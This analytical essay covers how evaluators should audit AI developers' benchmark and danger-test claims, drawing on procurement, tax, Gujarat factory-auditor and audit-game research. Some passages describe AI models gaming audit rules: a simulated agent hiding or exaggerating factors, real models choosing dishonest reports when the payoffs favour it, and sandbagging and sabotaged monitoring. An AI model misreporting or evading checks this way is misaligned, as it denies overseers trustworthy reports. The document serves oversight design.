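The two kinds of tolerance can be separated, as they are in public procurement. Bougheas and Worrall cite a 1984 inspection by the US Department of Defense, which found that contractors had inflated the prices of spare parts and tools in over a third of cases. The overpricing came to only 6% of the value of the equipment. They think some padding of this kind may be part of an efficient arrangement. But when a court found that the defence contractor Sundstrand had mixed commercial costs into its government accounts, the government recovered $200 million.

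Leniency makes sense for developers that come forward. Clausen (2012) analyses contracts in which an agent can hide bad news or counterfeit good news. The best policy rewards good news less when it looks suspicious, and is lenient towards bad news that the agent could have hidden, because this weakens the motive to hide it. A developer that publishes a worrying danger score, or admits that some of its passes came from cheating, has told the evaluator something it might never have found out. Leniency in these cases does little to weaken deterrence, but leniency after an audit exposes a developer gives others a reason to wait and see if they get caught.

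Audits will have little value if an evaluator spares offenders to secure their cooperation with the next one, because developers will learn that audit findings have no consequences. An evaluator may still be tempted to be lenient for this less principled reason.

### The case for zero tolerance

Opponents of tolerance can accept that nobody will audit every report, but they hold that an evaluator should never excuse a deliberate misreport it finds, however small.

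Insurance law has rules of this kind. Feinman (2016) describes clauses that void the whole policy over a misrepresentation. One example is the "Concealment, Fraud" clause in New York's 1943 standard fire policy, which became the model for many others. He treats careless mistakes as a separate problem.

An insurer can make small lies unprofitable by voiding the policy of anyone it catches lying. Suppose a policyholder with a genuine loss of $10,000 claims $10,500 and has a 10% chance of getting caught. If the insurer would refuse only the extra $500, the policyholder gains $450 on average by lying. If it would void the policy and refuse the whole claim, the policyholder loses $550 on average. An evaluator could similarly withdraw its endorsement from a developer's entire launch table if it finds one deliberately false score. A developer with 20 good results would then be foolish to inflate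 one score by two points, because it could lose the endorsement of all the others.

Developers that deliberately inflate a coding score by two points may well do the same with a dangerous-capability score, and often the same people will have prepared both. The cost argument counts only the harm from the inflated coding score. It omits the value of using a cheap test that outsiders can check to learn which developers to distrust on tests that outsiders can't run.

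A firm rule is also easier to keep. An evaluator that weighs every case will find reasons to excuse the developers it depends on, and each excuse will become a precedent. It has much less room to make excuses if it commits to publishing every deliberate misreport it finds than if it publishes only those it thinks matter.

For deliberate misreports, these arguments seem to me stronger than the case for an allowance, but they don't justify acting on every discrepancy. If an evaluator reruns 20 honestly reported tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. If a single flag voided the launch table, almost two-thirds of honest developers audited this way would lose theirs.

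Zero tolerance therefore has to depend on evidence of intent, such as a list of runs showing that the developer discarded four lower scores and described the fifth as typical. A small gap between the reported score and a rerun can justify asking for that list, but not punishing the developer. An evaluator that can't get the developer's records can't apply the rule fairly and will have to let small gaps pass.

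## Dividing audit effort among claims and developers

An evaluator that can't check everything has to choose which reports to check, and developers will adjust to its choice. If it always checks the same kind of claim, they can safely misreport the others. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### Three claims and too few audits

Suppose a developer publishes three claims. Inflating the first would earn it $1 million, the second $2 million and the third $4 million. Auditors catch every false claim they examine, and the developer then loses the gain from that claim and pays a $4 million penalty for it. The deterrence condition gives the audit rate each claim needs.

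| Claim | Gain from inflating it | Audit rate that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1m | 20% |
| Second | $2m | 33% |
| Third | $4m | 50% |

Deterring all three takes an average of 1.03 audits per launch, but the evaluator can do only 0.6, or three audits for every five launches. The best way to divide these audits depends on how many claims the developer can inflate.

If the developer can inflate only one claim, it will pick the most profitable, so the evaluator should make that maximum profit as small as possible. The evaluator starts by auditing the third claim 25% of the time, which cuts the expected profit from inflating it to $2 million, the same as for the second. The evaluator then raises the audit rates on the second and third claims until inflating either is worth $1 million, and spreads the remaining audit effort over all three. The final rates are about 2%, 19% and 39%, and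 inflating any one of the claims is worth $0.88 million. If the evaluator had audited each claim 20% of the time, inflating the third would have been worth $2.4 million.

A developer can still profit from lying, so these rates won't stop a developer that cares only about money. But a weaker aversion to lying, or a lower cost of faking the records, is now enough to keep a developer honest.

If the developer can inflate all three claims, equalising the rates works badly because each lie is still profitable and the developer will tell all of them. The evaluator does better to deter some lies completely and give up on the rest. It has enough audits to deter lies about either the first two claims, which takes 0.53 audits, or the third alone, which takes 0.5. It should choose the option that prevents more harm, which may differ from the one that removes more of the developer's gain. For example,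 the first two may matter more if the third is only a flattering coding score.

Follow-up checks can make the second situation more like the first. Suppose the evaluator audits at most one claim per launch, at the equalised rates, but checks the other two whenever it finds a false one. A developer that inflates all three then has a 60% chance of losing all its gains and paying three penalties, for an expected loss of $4.4 million. Its best option is to inflate a single claim, for an expected gain of $0.88 million. The evaluator needs a reserve to pay for the follow-up checks.

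### Which developers misreport

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a large population in which each member privately knows its type and reports a type to an authority. Higher reports bring higher payments. The authority announces in advance how often it will audit each possible report, and an audit always reveals whether the report is false. One of their examples is a US benefit for people who claim to have less than $2,000 in assets.

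In AI, the types could be four grades of model, which bring in $1 million (weak), $2 million (fair), $3 million (good) and $4 million (leading). A developer caught lying loses the value of the grade it claimed plus $2 million.

The expected value of a lie depends on the grade claimed and how often that grade is audited, but not on the developer's true grade. Suppose the best available lie has an expected value of $1.5 million. A developer with a weak model would earn $1 million by being honest, so it lies. The others would earn at least $2 million by being honest, so they tell the truth. In general, the developers that misreport are those with low true results, because developers with high results can honestly earn most of what a successful lie would bring.

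To hold every tempting lie down to the same value, u, the evaluator audits each claimed grade with probability

(value of the claimed grade − u) ÷ (total loss if caught).

The cutoff method of Meir and colleagues uses the same formula. Their method credits every developer with at least the cutoff, so weak developers have no reason to lie. Das and colleagues give no such credit, so weak developers keep lying unless the evaluator runs enough audits to stop them.

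| Claimed grade | Audit rate if everyone is to be honest | Audit rate if weak developers may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0% | 0% |
| Fair | 25% | Almost 0% |
| Good | 40% | 20% |
| Leading | 50% | 33% |

With 100 developers, 25 of each grade, getting every developer to report honestly takes about 29 audits, while the lenient plan takes about 13. Under the lenient plan, the evaluator can steer the weak developers towards claiming "fair", the least misleading lie, by auditing the higher grades very slightly more often than the formula requires. The lenient plan saves 16 audits but allows 25 exaggerated reports, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm those reports do. In one of Das and colleagues' simulations, when most of the population had the top type, the best policy was to let everyone claim it.

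Auditing at just below the required rate can greatly reduce the authority's payoff. In an example with two types, the low type always lies if the audit rate is below 25% and never lies if it is above. The authority's payoff jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.875 as the rate crosses 25%. At exactly 25%, the low type is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and Das and colleagues assume it does whatever is worst for the authority. An evaluator that is unsure of the right rate should therefore err on the high side.

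### When everyone claims to be the best

A fixed budget is less reliable than a fixed audit rate, because a rush of false claims lowers the chance that each one is audited. Suppose the evaluator can pay for only 15 audits and all 100 developers claim to be leading. Each has a 15% chance of being audited, so a false claim is worth $4 million − 0.15 × $6 million = $3.1 million. That is more than even a developer with a good model earns honestly, so no developer has a reason to withdraw its claim.

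Das and colleagues show that below a certain budget, the authority can't rule out this outcome however it divides its audits. In the example, that budget is 16.7 audits. With 17, the evaluator can carry out the lenient plan by promising to move its whole budget to the "leading" claims if too many appear. It expects to use only 13 audits, but it needs the other four to make the promise credible.

It might seem better to wait for all the reports before setting the audit rates. When each audit has a fixed cost and there is no budget limit, Das and colleagues prove that this brings no advantage under three assumptions:

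- The authority already knows how common each type is.
- Penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments.
- The population is so large that no single report changes the overall picture.

Waiting doesn't help because people respond only to the audit rates they end up facing, and the authority could have announced those rates at the start.

The third assumption fails for AI, where one developer's report can visibly change the field. Das and colleagues leave small populations and noisy audits as open problems. They offer a method for an authority that has to learn how common each type is as it goes along. But by their formula, ignoring constant factors, an evaluator that sorts models into ten grades would need well over 200 rounds before the method's guarantee meant much.

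### Audits around a pass mark

On a danger test, a developer may gain nothing more by reporting a score far below the trigger for a safeguard than by reporting one just below it. If the trigger is 50%, a developer avoids the safeguard whether it reports 5% or 49%.

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study this kind of pass mark. People report facts about themselves, and everyone whose score passes the mark gets the same benefit. The authority can audit a limited number of them, and anyone it catches lying loses the benefit and pays a fine. Estornell and colleagues find that the best policy sorts the reports into three groups:

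- Reports that must be true, which the authority never audits.
- Reports that must be false, which it always audits.
- Suspicious reports, which it audits at equal rates.

The audit rates are equal because every false claim that meets the pass mark is worth the same to the developer. If the authority audited some passing claims less often, developers who lie would choose to make those claims.

Suppose ten developers report scores below the trigger and the evaluator can run only two audits. Outside tests show that three of the models are too weak to reach 50%. If the evaluator skips those three, each of the other seven has a 29% chance of an audit, and with perfect detection a penalty of 2.5 times the gain from lying is enough to deter it. If the evaluator audits all ten at equal rates, the chance is 20% and the penalty has to be four times the gain.

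Equal audit rates conflict with focusing on results near a decision point. Honest errors near that point are the most likely to change a decision, so if the developer is merely careless, a report of 48% deserves more attention than one of 20%. But if the evaluator checks only scores between 40% and 50%, a dishonest developer will report 20%. The evaluator therefore needs to audit some low scores too.

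Equal audit rates are exactly right only if all lies are equally easy to tell and to detect. If the true score is 52%, a rerun is more likely to catch a developer that reports 20% than one that reports 48%, so the evaluator can audit very low scores somewhat less often. How much less often depends on how the developer got the low score. A rerun can expose falsified results, but it might miss weak elicitation if the evaluator makes the same mistakes.

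The problem is harder when only a fixed number of places are available, such as the top three on a leaderboard, because a developer's reward then depends on everyone else's reports. Estornell and colleagues prove that auditing the winners at equal rates is still close to optimal. If the evaluator audits one of the three winners at random, a developer can't expect to gain by lying as long as the penalty is at least twice the value of a place. Auditing the losers would be wasted effort, since any lies they told earned them nothing.

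### A low report that attracts no check

If the evaluator investigates only developers that report a danger, a developer that reports none will never be audited, so no penalty can deter it from lying.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a different setting in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They asked each language model how much each part of a question had influenced its answer. A checker could test a part by changing it a few times and seeing how often the answer changed. The model lost points for any gap between its report and the result of the check.

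With so few changes, the checks were noisy, so even honest reports lost some points. If the checker concentrated on the parts the model called important, the model could avoid any loss by reporting that nothing had mattered. Under this rule, a simulated agent that always chose the best-scoring report hid 36.9% of the factors. When the checker instead reserved 10% of its budget for checks that didn't depend on the report, about 98% of reports were truthful.

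The study concerned models' explanations, not companies, and the 98% comes from the simulated agent. Zhang and colleagues also tested five real models. When given a table of expected payoffs, these models chose honest or dishonest reports almost exactly as the incentives implied. They responded much more weakly when given only a description of the audit rule.

The 10% figure is probably far too low for AI developers. Suppose an evaluator receives 20 danger reports a year and can afford five audits. Reserving 10% of the budget gives half an audit a year, so a developer that reports no danger has a 2.5% chance of a check. If audits expose 80% of misreports, the penalty has to be 49 times the gain to deter lying. A small reserve worked for Zhang and colleagues because the simulated agent gained nothing from a false report except avoiding a check, whereas a false report may also let a developer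 launch its model earlier.

The evaluator should therefore use most of its danger audits to check reassuring reports. For capability claims, it should check the high ones more, because developers who lie about capabilities overstate them. Someone still has to investigate reported dangers, but the money for that should come from a separate budget so that it doesn't reduce the checks on developers that report none.

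Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the agent a bonus for each factor that it reported and the checker verified. The agent then exaggerated factors that had no influence. An evaluator that rewarded developers for every danger they disclosed might likewise receive long lists of trivial dangers.

### Random private tests

An evaluator also has to divide its effort among the abilities it could test. If developers know which tests it will use, they can train for those and neglect everything else, even without seeing the questions.

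Truong, Wang and colleagues model this in *Strategic Evaluation* as a game between an evaluator and a developer that may know about more kinds of task than the evaluator does. They prove that a fixed, published set of tests cannot guarantee the best result for society if it omits tasks that matter. If the evaluator instead draws a test at random from a private pool, the developer does best to prepare for everything it thinks the pool might contain, which may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

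Each use of the pool gives some of this advantage away. Suppose there are N kinds of task and the evaluator reveals k of them in each round. After t rounds, Truong and colleagues' upper limit on the harm from specialised training has reached a share of its maximum equal to

kt ÷ (kt + N).

With 400 kinds of task, the limit grows as follows.

| Tasks revealed per round | After 10 rounds | After 40 rounds |
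|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 80% |

Using 40 tasks instead of 10 roughly halves the noise in the score, but the limit reaches 50% in a quarter of the time. The evaluator can counter the leak by adding what its pool lacks, which it can learn from users' complaints, for example. In Truong and colleagues' model, an evaluator that makes such corrections four times as often should use about twice as many tasks per round. They tested the model on simulated skills derived from the answers of 48 AI models to a large public test. Without corrections, the harm from specialised training kept growing over 200 rounds, but with them it peaked and then fell.

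They note that many benchmarks publish all their tasks and rarely update them, which is the worst combination. Adding new tasks is also slow. They report that HELM, a well-known collection of tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

Their model assumes accurate scores and is about what developers train for, so it doesn't show that random private tests deter false reports. But an auditor can use the same pool to expose omitted tests and memorised items, and must ration it for the same reason. An evaluator with 2,000 private items that uses 420 in each rerun can run only four audits before it has to reuse some. Private items are therefore best saved for important claims that no public test can check.

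Outsiders can't easily check an evaluator that keeps its tests private. The evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing test items after it retires them.

### Evidence from factories and taxpayers

Theories conflict on how closely audits should follow suspicion. Targeting puts audits where misreports are most likely, but random selection means that no developer can count on avoiding one. Regulators have faced this choice for longer than AI evaluators have, and two large studies have measured parts of the tradeoff.

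In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate for a group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such experiments, each factory was due one inspection in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator's own engineers and scientists did the inspections, so the results are not evidence about auditors whom factories pay.

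The factories in this group complied only slightly more than the others. Duflo and colleagues suspected that random selection was the reason, and used the data to estimate how the regulator normally chose which factories to inspect. They found that half the factories got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

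An earlier version, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), helps explain the difference. The regulator imposed high costs mainly on extreme polluters, and random inspections found fewer of them than ordinary inspections did, so a random inspection cost a factory only about half as much on average. More inspections do little to deter factories that expect no serious penalty.

This is strong evidence for targeting, although the threefold difference comes from a model fitted to the experiment rather than a direct comparison of two groups. The regulator also had poor information about pollution and could have done even better with better monitoring. Its results suggest that an AI evaluator can benefit from acting on even rough suspicions.

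Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, studied in-person audits of US taxpayers who filed between 2010 and 2014, using the tax authority's accounts and its logs of what each audit involved. On average, a dollar spent on audits brought in $2.17 at first, but the return varied widely with income. These figures come from an earlier draft of the paper (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023).

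| Taxpayer's income | Average cost of an audit | Initial revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $0.96 |
| Top 1% | $11,382 | $4.25 |
| Top 0.1% | $15,170 | $6.29 |

Audits of the rich cost up to three times as much as other audits, but they found far more unpaid tax. Similarly, one expensive check of a high-stakes evaluation claim can be a better use of money than several cheap checks of unimportant claims.

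Most of the benefit came after the audit, because audited taxpayers went on to pay more tax. Boning and colleagues measured this effect using audits that the authority had assigned at random, following taxpayers for up to 14 years. The extra payments were worth 3.2 times what the audit itself had found. For the bottom half of taxpayers, the average audit cost more than it initially raised. Including the later payments, an additional dollar spent on audits returned about $5 for that group and more than $12 for the top tenth.

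The random audits were needed because the taxpayers an agency picks for audit are unusual to begin with. An earlier study had concluded that audits didn't deter taxpayers in the top fifth. Boning and colleagues attribute that finding to a statistical error, since people with an exceptionally high income in one year tend to earn less afterwards whether or not anyone audits them. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake if it audits developers after surprisingly high scores, because their next scores will probably be less surprising even if the audits have no effect.

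Boning and colleagues compare audits of different income groups rather than targeted audits with random ones, so their results support targeting only indirectly. They also found that the time auditors spent directly on audits made up 20% of the total cost, so an evaluator that budgets only for its testers' hours will run out of money early.

### A dozen developers instead of thousands

An AI evaluator should target claims more than companies, giving every developer a real chance of being audited on its important claims. Gujarat's regulator could neglect half of its factories because the typical one probably mattered little, but a single false report about a model's dangers from any of the dozen frontier developers could do serious harm.

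An evaluator can make some audits random and still keep most of the value of targeting. Suppose a well-targeted audit is worth three times as much as a random one, as in the Gujarat simulations. If a random audit is worth 1 unit, ten targeted audits are worth 30 units and ten random ones are worth 10. Making two of the ten random gives a total of 26, or 13% less than targeting them all, and no developer can then be sure that an unremarkable report won't be audited.

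With so few developers, however, random audits provide little evidence of how common misreporting is. The tax authority could measure deterrence because it randomly audited many people. An AI evaluator would need years to collect enough results, and by then the developers and their models would have changed.

Having few developers to audit also has advantages. The evaluator can tell each one exactly which claims it might check and what records to keep. It can learn how each company runs its tests, so later audits take less work. And because the evaluator will deal with the same developers again within months, an audit that finds no misreporting may still change how a developer prepares its next report, as audits did with taxpayers.

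But developers also learn about the evaluator. They will notice if it has checked coding scores at four launches in a row and never asked about biology. Choosing claims by lottery, with higher odds for the more important ones, lets the evaluator target its audits without becoming predictable.

### Timing

Audits that come at known times are easy to evade. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reported a result in each of 12 rounds and overstated the result by five points whenever it thought it wouldn't be caught. When the company knew which four rounds the auditor would check, it reported honestly in those rounds and the auditor never caught it. When the auditor chose the rounds at random and kept them secret, it caught the company in all 30 simulations, usually within the first few rounds.

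An evaluator of AI models can't choose when developers publish, but it can avoid revealing when it will have no audits left. If it spends its whole budget on the first six launches of the year, no later launch will be audited. It could instead decide at the start of the year to audit, for example, the second, fifth and ninth launches, and seal the list, as deVadoss suggests for audits of real use. Developers would then learn only afterwards which launches it had picked.

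Keeping audit times secret doesn't help if the company can provide too little evidence for the auditor to contradict its report. In another of Burnat and Davidson's simulations, the company based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. This widened the auditor's margin of error from about 3 points to almost 10, so the auditor didn't flag a five-point overstatement even when it checked. With a rule that flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases, the auditor caught the company at the first audit. An AI evaluator could set a similar minimum for the number of items and runs behind a claim, though it would need exceptions for tests with only a few dozen tasks.

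For danger tests, the timing of an audit also determines whether it can prevent harm. An audit that finishes a month after release may lead to a penalty for the developer, but by then people have used the model for a month without a safeguard it needed. If the evaluator can get access before release, it should audit danger tests then and leave coding scores until after release, when anyone can rerun the tests.

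### Past record

Catching a developer in one misreport justifies auditing it much more often, though a single clean audit justifies only a slight reduction. Suppose one developer in five is careless and misreports half the time, while the others misreport 2% of the time. An evaluator that can't tell them apart would expect 11.6% of reports to be false. If a perfect audit then exposes a misreport, there is an 86% chance that the developer is careless and a 43% chance that its next report is false. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the next report is false falls only to 7%.

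Extra audits after a misreport also add to the penalty. If each audit costs an honest developer $250,000, counting staff time and the risk of a false alarm, four extra audits add $1 million. In the main deterrence example, this raises the penalty from $3 million to $4 million and lowers the required audit rate from 50% to 42%.

Burnat and Davidson simulated an auditor that checked every fourth round until it found a gap of more than four points, then checked every round. When a company overstated all its results, this auditor left four of the 12 reports unaudited, compared with eight for an auditor that checked every third round, but it needed twice as many audits. A company that knew the regular audit dates could avoid triggering the extra audits by reporting honestly in those rounds. The simulation has no gains or penalties and gives the auditor perfect knowledge of the true results, so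 it shows how such rules can fail but doesn't predict how real companies would behave.

A developer's past record can mislead the evaluator in other ways. If two developers are equally honest but the evaluator audits one five times as often, it will find about five times as many errors from that developer. The evaluator should therefore compare errors found per audit, using only audits it chose at random, because it aims the others at suspicious reports. It should also give less weight to misreports that a developer corrected on its own than to those that an audit exposed.

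A developer's good record on cheap public tests is also weak evidence that it reports danger tests honestly. It could report every coding score honestly for two years and then understate the one result that would delay a launch. A clean history can justify fewer checks on coding scores, but the audit rate for danger tests should stay high enough to deter misreporting even by a developer that has never been caught.

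## Who pays the auditor and who acts on the findings

An auditor may find a misreport and not disclose it. This weakens deterrence as much as failing to penalize developers that are caught. More money pays for more audits, but it doesn't make auditors disclose what they find. In the main example, if auditors disclose only half of the misreports they find, the evaluator has to audit every report instead of half of them.

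An auditor has a reason to keep quiet when it needs something from the developer, usually fees, access to models or permission to publish. Suppose a developer's business brings an auditing firm a profit of $100,000 a year, and the firm hopes to keep it for five years. If exposing a serious misreport makes the firm 40 percentage points more likely to lose the client, honesty costs it $200,000 on average. If someone rechecks one audit in five and would notice the omission, honesty pays only if getting caught would cost the firm more than $1 million. (These numbers are illustrative, as are the others below that have no named source.)

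An evaluator that turns down fees can still depend on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, and that evaluators need their goodwill to see future models. A non-profit that embarrasses a developer may not get early access to the next model, and then it can't do the work its donors fund. Some contracts also give the developer a say over publication, as METR's did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

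### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from Gujarat, whose regulator also took part in the factory inspection experiment described earlier. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies the private auditors that some highly polluting factories there must hire. These auditors visit a factory three times a year, measure its pollution and send a report to the factory and the regulator.

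Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical factory in the study cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800), so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

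Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a reformed system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
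- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges recheck some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors, so they could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings reported as within the limit over the share that rechecks found | 29 points | 5 points |
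| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that rechecks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the dust limit, but rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that were within the limit but not suspiciously low.

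The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories in the reformed group, so the drop wasn't only because the reform attracted more honest firms.

Pollution also fell at those factories, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average fall depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the fall to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

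They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits, but call these figures "far from definitive". The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they checked.

### What evaluators of AI could copy

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so nobody knows which of them an AI evaluator could leave out. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this part had its own effect, but the researchers had no randomised comparison for it. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor can take a higher fee and do no more work. An auditor assigned at random still has to cut corners if the fee is below the cost of an audit.

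The central fund is the easiest part to transfer, because it only requires developers or someone else to pay into it. With the fund, the auditing firm in the earlier example would no longer stand to lose $200,000 by being honest, provided the developer also has no say in who gets the next job.

Random assignment is harder with few evaluators to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. These organisations also focus on different risks. For example, Apollo Research mostly tests for deception, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. A lottery would have to draw separately within each specialty, and with two or three candidates in each, a developer could often guess which one would be chosen.

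A new auditor also has to learn how a developer runs its tests. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when getting to know a client is expensive. For AI, a term of two or three years might work, as long as the developer can't shorten or renew it.

If a second evaluator repeated one audit in five from start to finish, the total cost of auditing would rise by at most 20%. With a dozen audits a year, that means two or three repeats. It would be cheaper for the first evaluator to keep its transcripts and the second to read a random sample of them instead.

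Paying evaluators for accuracy works better for some AI audits than others. A second rerun on the same items can show whether the first evaluator did its work properly. But when METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, it had to judge whether an argument was convincing, and the right answer to that can't be measured. Paying evaluators to agree with each other on such questions would reward them for giving the conclusion they expect their colleagues to reach.

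### Why bounties fail

One option is to pay auditors for each failure they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a government that wants careful auditors but can't tell them from careless ones. In the model, every AI company must use an auditor. A careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example, and a careless one never does. Companies can see which kind they have before deciding whether to be safe.

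Suppose careful auditing costs $1 million more than an auditor can earn from it, while careless auditing breaks even. The table shows what each auditor earns if companies behave safely only when their auditor is careful.

| Government payment | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2m to every auditor | $0.2m | $1.2m |
| $1.2m for each unsafe company caught | −$1m | $0 |
| $1.2m to every auditor, withdrawn if it missed an unsafe company | $0.2m | $0 |

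Under the bounty, a careful auditor deters companies from unsafe behaviour, so it has no violations to catch and loses $1 million. It then stops being careful, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the careful auditor never collects it. Bova recommends the third scheme, which pays auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour and takes the money back if they let unsafe behaviour through.

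The third scheme depends on the government learning what auditors missed, and the table assumes it always does. If the government discovers only one missed failure in five, a careless auditor keeps its payment 80% of the time, and the payment has to rise to $5 million before careful work is more profitable. The government could instead take away something worth more than the payment, such as the auditor's licence.

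Bova expects governments to learn of missed failures by monitoring AI incidents. That may work for everyday harms, but a model can have a dangerous ability for years before anyone uses it, so a careless audit might go unnoticed until a catastrophe. For tests of dangerous abilities, withdrawing payment should therefore depend on random rechecks, as pay for accuracy did in Gujarat.

The result also comes from a simplified market in which 50 auditors and 50 companies gradually imitate whoever earns most. Paying auditors helped less when the market was concentrated in about ten AI companies, which is worrying because there are only about a dozen frontier developers. The scheme also slows some low-risk companies. But the argument against bounties applies regardless of the number of companies, as long as companies can tell a careful auditor from a careless one and adjust.

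### An evaluator that sells to developers

An evaluator can also favour paying developers without hiding anything. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers, investors, a regulator, the press and an evaluator that publishes benchmark scores. Each run covered 40 monthly rounds. In one version, the evaluator became a company that depended partly on developers for its income. It differed from the ordinary evaluator in three main ways:

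- Developers could pay to submit several entries per round, and only their best score counted.
- Those that paid got early information about how new benchmarks would be scored.
- Developers with rich parent companies had extra money to spend on entries.

Dave and colleagues ran this version with two kinds of simulated decision-maker, fixed rules and language models. With fixed rules, the market became slightly more concentrated on average over 30 pairs of runs, while with language models it became slightly less concentrated in both pairs of runs. Neither result is strong enough to establish an effect. In the two language-model pairs, the gap between benchmark scores and what customers got from the models widened by about 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

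This simulation is very weak evidence about real evaluators. Its assumptions alone would lead one to expect a wider gap, since the best score from several entries is usually too high. The researchers also chose the size of the early-access advantage and removed a reporting delay to make the effect as strong as possible. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses.

The hypothesis is still useful, because the evaluator in this simulation never reports a false score. Every developer can buy the same service, but richer developers can buy more of it. Rules against bribery or payment for favourable results wouldn't stop this, so an evaluator would have to limit the number of entries, publish all of them, or refuse to sell them.

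Paying for a benchmark can create a similar advantage. Dave and colleagues mention OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath as an example of a developer sponsoring a test, and warn that a sponsor may learn what scores well on a test before its competitors do. An evaluator that accepts such money should at least state next to the sponsor's score what the sponsor has seen of the test.

### Four levels of assurance

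An independent auditor can still miss deception if it sees too little information. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Deception it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safety filters on or off, plus selected documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
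| 2, moderate | Also samples of training and test logs, computing records, past incidents and staff across the company | Hidden training runs, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
| 3, high | All models, training data and relevant communications, with authority to look into anything | Sabotaged monitoring, or several parties colluding | Several million dollars a year |
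| 4, very high | Also tamper-evident records, physical hardware and premises at short notice | Only entirely new methods of evasion or unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues give these cost estimates with "very high uncertainty". The estimates are for audits much broader than the $100,000 audit in the main example, which checks a single report. A Level 1 audit covers one system and takes weeks or a few months. A Level 2 audit also looks at the company's practices and takes months. The two highest levels require years of continuous work.

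They recommend Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought Level 2 would become feasible by the middle of the year with some investment. Level 3 looked very difficult and Level 4 infeasible at the time, but they thought Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

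The difference between the first two levels matters most for misreporting. A Level 1 auditor can run its own tests and notice that a model is more dangerous than its developer claimed, but it largely trusts the company's account of its own work, so it couldn't find four discarded runs. A Level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's internal tests and compares them with the logs, so it can detect cherry-picked results. It also looks for sandbagging and checks that the model it tested is the one on sale. Level 1 audits aren't enough to deter deliberate misreports about danger, however often they are done.

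One Level 2 audit a year for each of a dozen developers would cost at least $12 million. Level 1 audits would cost between $3.6 million and $7.2 million but would miss the main form of selective reporting. An evaluator that can't afford Level 2 audits for everyone would probably do better to run them on the few developers with the most dangerous models than to give every developer a Level 1 audit.

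The levels set weaker requirements for payment than for access. Brundage and colleagues let the developer pay the auditor until Level 3. At Level 2, they ask for safeguards such as disclosed contract terms, several sources of revenue and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. Gujarat's old system also had safeguards, including certification and rotation, but its auditors still filed false reports. A Level 2 auditor might therefore find cherry-picking and leave it out of its report.

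Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's payment should never depend on the result, but that this alone isn't enough, because the auditor may still want the next contract. They call for progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026.

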